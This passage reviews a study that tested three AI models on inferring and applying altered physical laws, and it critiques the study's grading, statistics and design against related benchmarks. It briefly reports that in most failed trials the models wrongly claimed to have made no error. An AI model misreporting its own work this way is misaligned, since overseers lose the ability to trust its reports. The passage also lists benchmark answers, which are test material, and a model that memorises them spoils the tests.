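Each stage ran in a new session, and in the second and third stages the model received only its own final text from the previous stage. Lists of banned words, including "acceleration" and "energy", were meant to keep it from falling back on textbook physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through every world five times. The table shows how many of the 15 trials passed each part.

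| World | Induction | Formulation | Prediction | Organization of the rules | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 10 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decay World | 7 | 4 | 1 | Not judged | 0 |

The last column gives the headline result, which is a strict measure because, as with an all-variants score, a trial fails if any part of it fails. In the F = mv world, a trial had to pass eight judgments, five of them predictions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each judgment would pass only 43% of its trials (0.9⁸), about the same as the 6 of 15 (40%) that Zhang reports.

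Some failures also had little to do with physics. In the F = mv world, where Newton's formulas give wrong answers, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and predicted correctly in all five trials, but it failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. If only predictions counted, the three models would have passed 14 of 15 trials in that world.

Those predictions also cast doubt on Zhang's account of Gemini. Gemini failed induction in four of its five trials, which Zhang attributes to it bringing back F = ma. But in three of those four trials, it then got every prediction right. If its rules had contained F = ma, at least some of its predictions should have been Newtonian, so the faults in its rules were probably narrower.

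Some answers in the Aristotelian world depend on knowing Aristotle, which they shouldn't in a test meant to exclude recall. One question is about a feather in a chamber with no air. The approved answer is that such a chamber can't exist, because Aristotle rejected the vacuum, but none of the 12 observations implies this. According to the observations, a pebble falls more slowly through honey than through air, from which one could reasonably conclude that a feather would fall easily with no air. Claude predicted that it would fall straight down and was marked wrong.

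Another response counted against Claude because it included the sentence "I will not silently import a standard-physics answer" and then an example of such an answer. The rules prohibited mentioning a banned idea even to reject it, but a careful physicist might well write the same thing.

### Right direction, wrong amount

Zhang considers the predictions in Decay World the most important result. Four of the five predictions in each trial are numerical, for a total of 60 over 15 trials. All 60 had the right direction of change, but only 37 had the right amount. In the other 23, the models typically stated the 1% decay correctly but then used a relation from standard physics, most often by letting the energy decay instead of the quantity in question. In the F = mv world, the models made this mistake in none of 45 predictions.

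The energy of a pendulum or a flywheel depends on the square of its swing or its spin. If the energy loses 1% per second, the swing or spin therefore loses only about half as much:

| Situation | If the quantity itself loses 1% per second | If the energy loses 1% per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum released at 10°, after 30 s | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Flywheel spinning at 200 rad/s, after 100 s | 73 rad/s | 121 rad/s |
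| Sealed tea at 400 K, after 60 s | 219 K | 219 K |

The fourth situation is a marble in orbit, whose radius should shrink from 1.0 m to 0.55 m in 60 s.

Zhang concludes that the models have a good qualitative sense of an unfamiliar world but can't calculate in it. The difference between 0 of 45 and 23 of 60 is too large to be chance, but there are several possible explanations besides the models having reverted to Newtonian physics.

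The direction of change was easy to get right. Everything in Decay World shrinks, so a model can get all 60 directions right from that fact alone. In the F = mv world, the direction doesn't distinguish the two laws, since a stone takes longer to fall from a taller tower under both.

The amounts in the F = mv world were easy to predict too. The models had to say how much further a block pushed with a constant force travels in twice the time, how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as tall, and how much longer a block twice as heavy takes to cover the same distance. The factors are 4, √2 and √2 under Newton's law, but all three are 2 under the altered law, which a model could also get by guessing that everything is proportional. The 45 correct predictions are therefore good evidence that the models did not use F = ma, but weaker evidence that they derived their answers from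 the altered law.

Decay World's central rule is also flawed, because it can't hold for every directly measurable quantity at once. A pendulum bob's height above its lowest point and its angle are both directly measurable, but the height is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. If the angle loses 1% per second, the height must lose about 2%. A solver who applies the 1% to the height gets 8.6°, the same answer that would make a solver seem to have gone back to reasoning about energy. The observations favor 7.4°, because one of them gives the swing of a weight on a spring, which loses 1% per second, but 8.6° is still a defensible answer under the rule.

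Errors from earlier stages may have caused other wrong amounts. Only three of the 15 trials in Decay World passed both stages before prediction. The other 12, which supplied 48 of the 60 numerical predictions, started from rules the judges had found faulty. The most common fault at induction was not recognizing that all systems share one rate. A model that wrote a separate rule for pendulums and followed it could get the wrong amount without slipping back. Inherited errors can't explain every failure, though, because the three trials with sound rules also failed at least one prediction each.

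Models may also be better at comparing than at calculating. *PhysMent* (2026) gave models, including the three that Zhang tested, physics problems to investigate in a simulator. The models did significantly better at identifying which object has some property than at computing a value. Zhang would need to test the same four calculations under ordinary physics to show how much of the difficulty comes from the altered law.

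### Few trials and fallible judges

With 15 trials per world, a pass rate of 6 in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 64%, and a pass rate of 0 in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Each model had only five trials, and Zhang warns against ranking the models on that basis.

Two language models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, judged every response. In all three worlds, they disagreed so often that a human had to settle the disputes. In the first audited round of the Aristotelian world, the human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. In the F = mv world, the human sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. In Decay World, 16 of the GPT judge's 18 disputed verdicts were based on a word that was either missing from the response or not banned.

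The audit caught these errors because the judges disagreed, so it could not catch a mistake that both made. Even official answers can be badly wrong. Ansari and colleagues cite a PHYBench problem on relative velocity whose official answer always works out to zero. The judges come from the same families as two of the three tested models, and the third, Gemini, did worst overall. Zhang did not measure whether the judges favored models from their own families.

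The review stage has a similar problem. In 22 of the 30 trials with a failure in the first three stages, the model wrongly reported that it had made no error. Poor self-criticism surely explains some of these reports. But a model that finds no error in its physics can't be expected to report that "denser" came too close to a banned word.

### Finding a law is harder than using one

Zhang says the study tests whether a model can infer a rule from examples, and that stating the rule would measure a different ability. A student who works out a block's speed from Newton's laws doesn't have to discover those laws first, so even a perfect version of Zhang's test would not isolate the kind of derivation the ramp problem requires.

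*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much discovery adds to the difficulty. Its benchmark pairs each scientific law with an altered version that has, for example, a different exponent or an extra interaction between the inputs. When nine models had to write down the law after seeing four observations, they found the exact formula for 58.6% of the classical laws and none of the altered ones.

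The drop is large, but the two tasks are very different. A model that recognizes which classical law is involved can write it from memory and hardly needs the data. It has to infer an altered law from the observations, and four observations are seldom enough to determine an arbitrary formula. For laws from papers published between April and September 2026, chosen to be newer than the models' training data, the models found 21.3% of the originals and 8.9% of the altered versions. Memory of those papers can't explain the remaining gap, so altered formulas may be stranger and harder to guess than real ones.

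Partial success can also come from memory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a case in which all 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, but none found the full altered law that the data followed.

Discovering a law is harder still when models aren't told there is one to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let models push balls around a simulated room and build instruments, and told them only to explore. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while whenever the model pushed or threw something. GPT-6 Astra identified an altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and 11 other models never did. Telling GPT-6 Astra that laws might have changed, and giving it a clue,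 raised its rate to 28.6%. These rates are very low for one of the strongest models of late 2026, but they have almost nothing to do with whether it could solve a ramp problem under a law it had read.

Programming tasks allow a more direct comparison. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as o4-mini almost always worked out what a program would do after a stated change, but got less than half right when they first had to infer a hidden fact from the program's earlier behavior. If physics is similar, Zhang's pass rates considerably understate how well models apply an altered law.

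### When the question states the change

Few physics tests tell the model what the altered law is, and none seems to combine this with a substantial set of calculations. The closest is a question in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 models. The question doubles the gravitational constant and asks whether an iron ball or a feather dropped from 100 m in a vacuum lands first. They land together, as they would with ordinary gravity, so a model can ignore the change and still be right. Asking for the fall time would have been a better test, since doubling the constant shortens it from 4.5 s to 3.2 s.

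Pei and colleagues found that many models did well on their altered-physics questions but none was perfect, and they infer that the models' understanding is more associative than deductive. The evidence for this inference is thin, because the models explained their answers to only a handful of prompts and a single language model graded the explanations.

Other studies change the strength of gravity in images or videos. *NewtPhys* (2026) reports that 54 models did reasonably well on "what if" questions about altered scenes, though their scores dropped when gravity was ten times weaker. *QuantiPhy* (2025) describes a simulated basketball that accelerated at only about 1 m/s², but ChatGPT-5.1 ignored the video and assumed normal gravity. This is a clear case of a model relying on memory instead of the evidence, but it is a single example, and the model had to read the acceleration from the video.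 Changing g also doesn't change how the problem is solved, so even a correct answer would only have required putting a different number into the usual formula.

The best evidence on whether models follow stated rules comes from logic. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on arguments whose logic agreed or conflicted with known facts. The models scored 72% when the two agreed and 58% when they conflicted, although they were told to ignore what is true in reality. Asking them first whether a conclusion was believable cut the gap from 14 points to 7. The models could evidently do more of the logic than their first scores suggested, but their knowledge of the world interfered.

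A comparable physics test could use a whole family of laws. Let force equal mass times the nth rate of change of position, where the first is velocity, the second acceleration and the third the rate at which acceleration changes. If a block starts from rest, with no initial acceleration in the third case, the distance it covers is proportional to tⁿ. On a ramp of the same slope and twice the length, its time is therefore multiplied by the nth root of 2:

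| Force equals mass times | Time on the original ramp | Time on the longer ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Acceleration (Newton's law) | 2.0 s | 2.83 s |
| Rate of change of acceleration | 2.0 s | 2.52 s |

The last row is the most useful because both likely shortcuts give wrong answers. The correct answer is 2.52 s, but a model that reverts to Newton's law would answer 2.83 s, and one that assumes proportionality would answer 4.0 s. The ordinary problem is a fair control because the final calculation is about equally hard under Newton's law and the table's third law. The test would also need an easier question about the new law, like those that Wu and colleagues used.

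If problems like these became common in training data, the nth root of 2 would become another pattern for models to retrieve. The test would then need laws of a different form, such as a force that depends on how far the block has already traveled.
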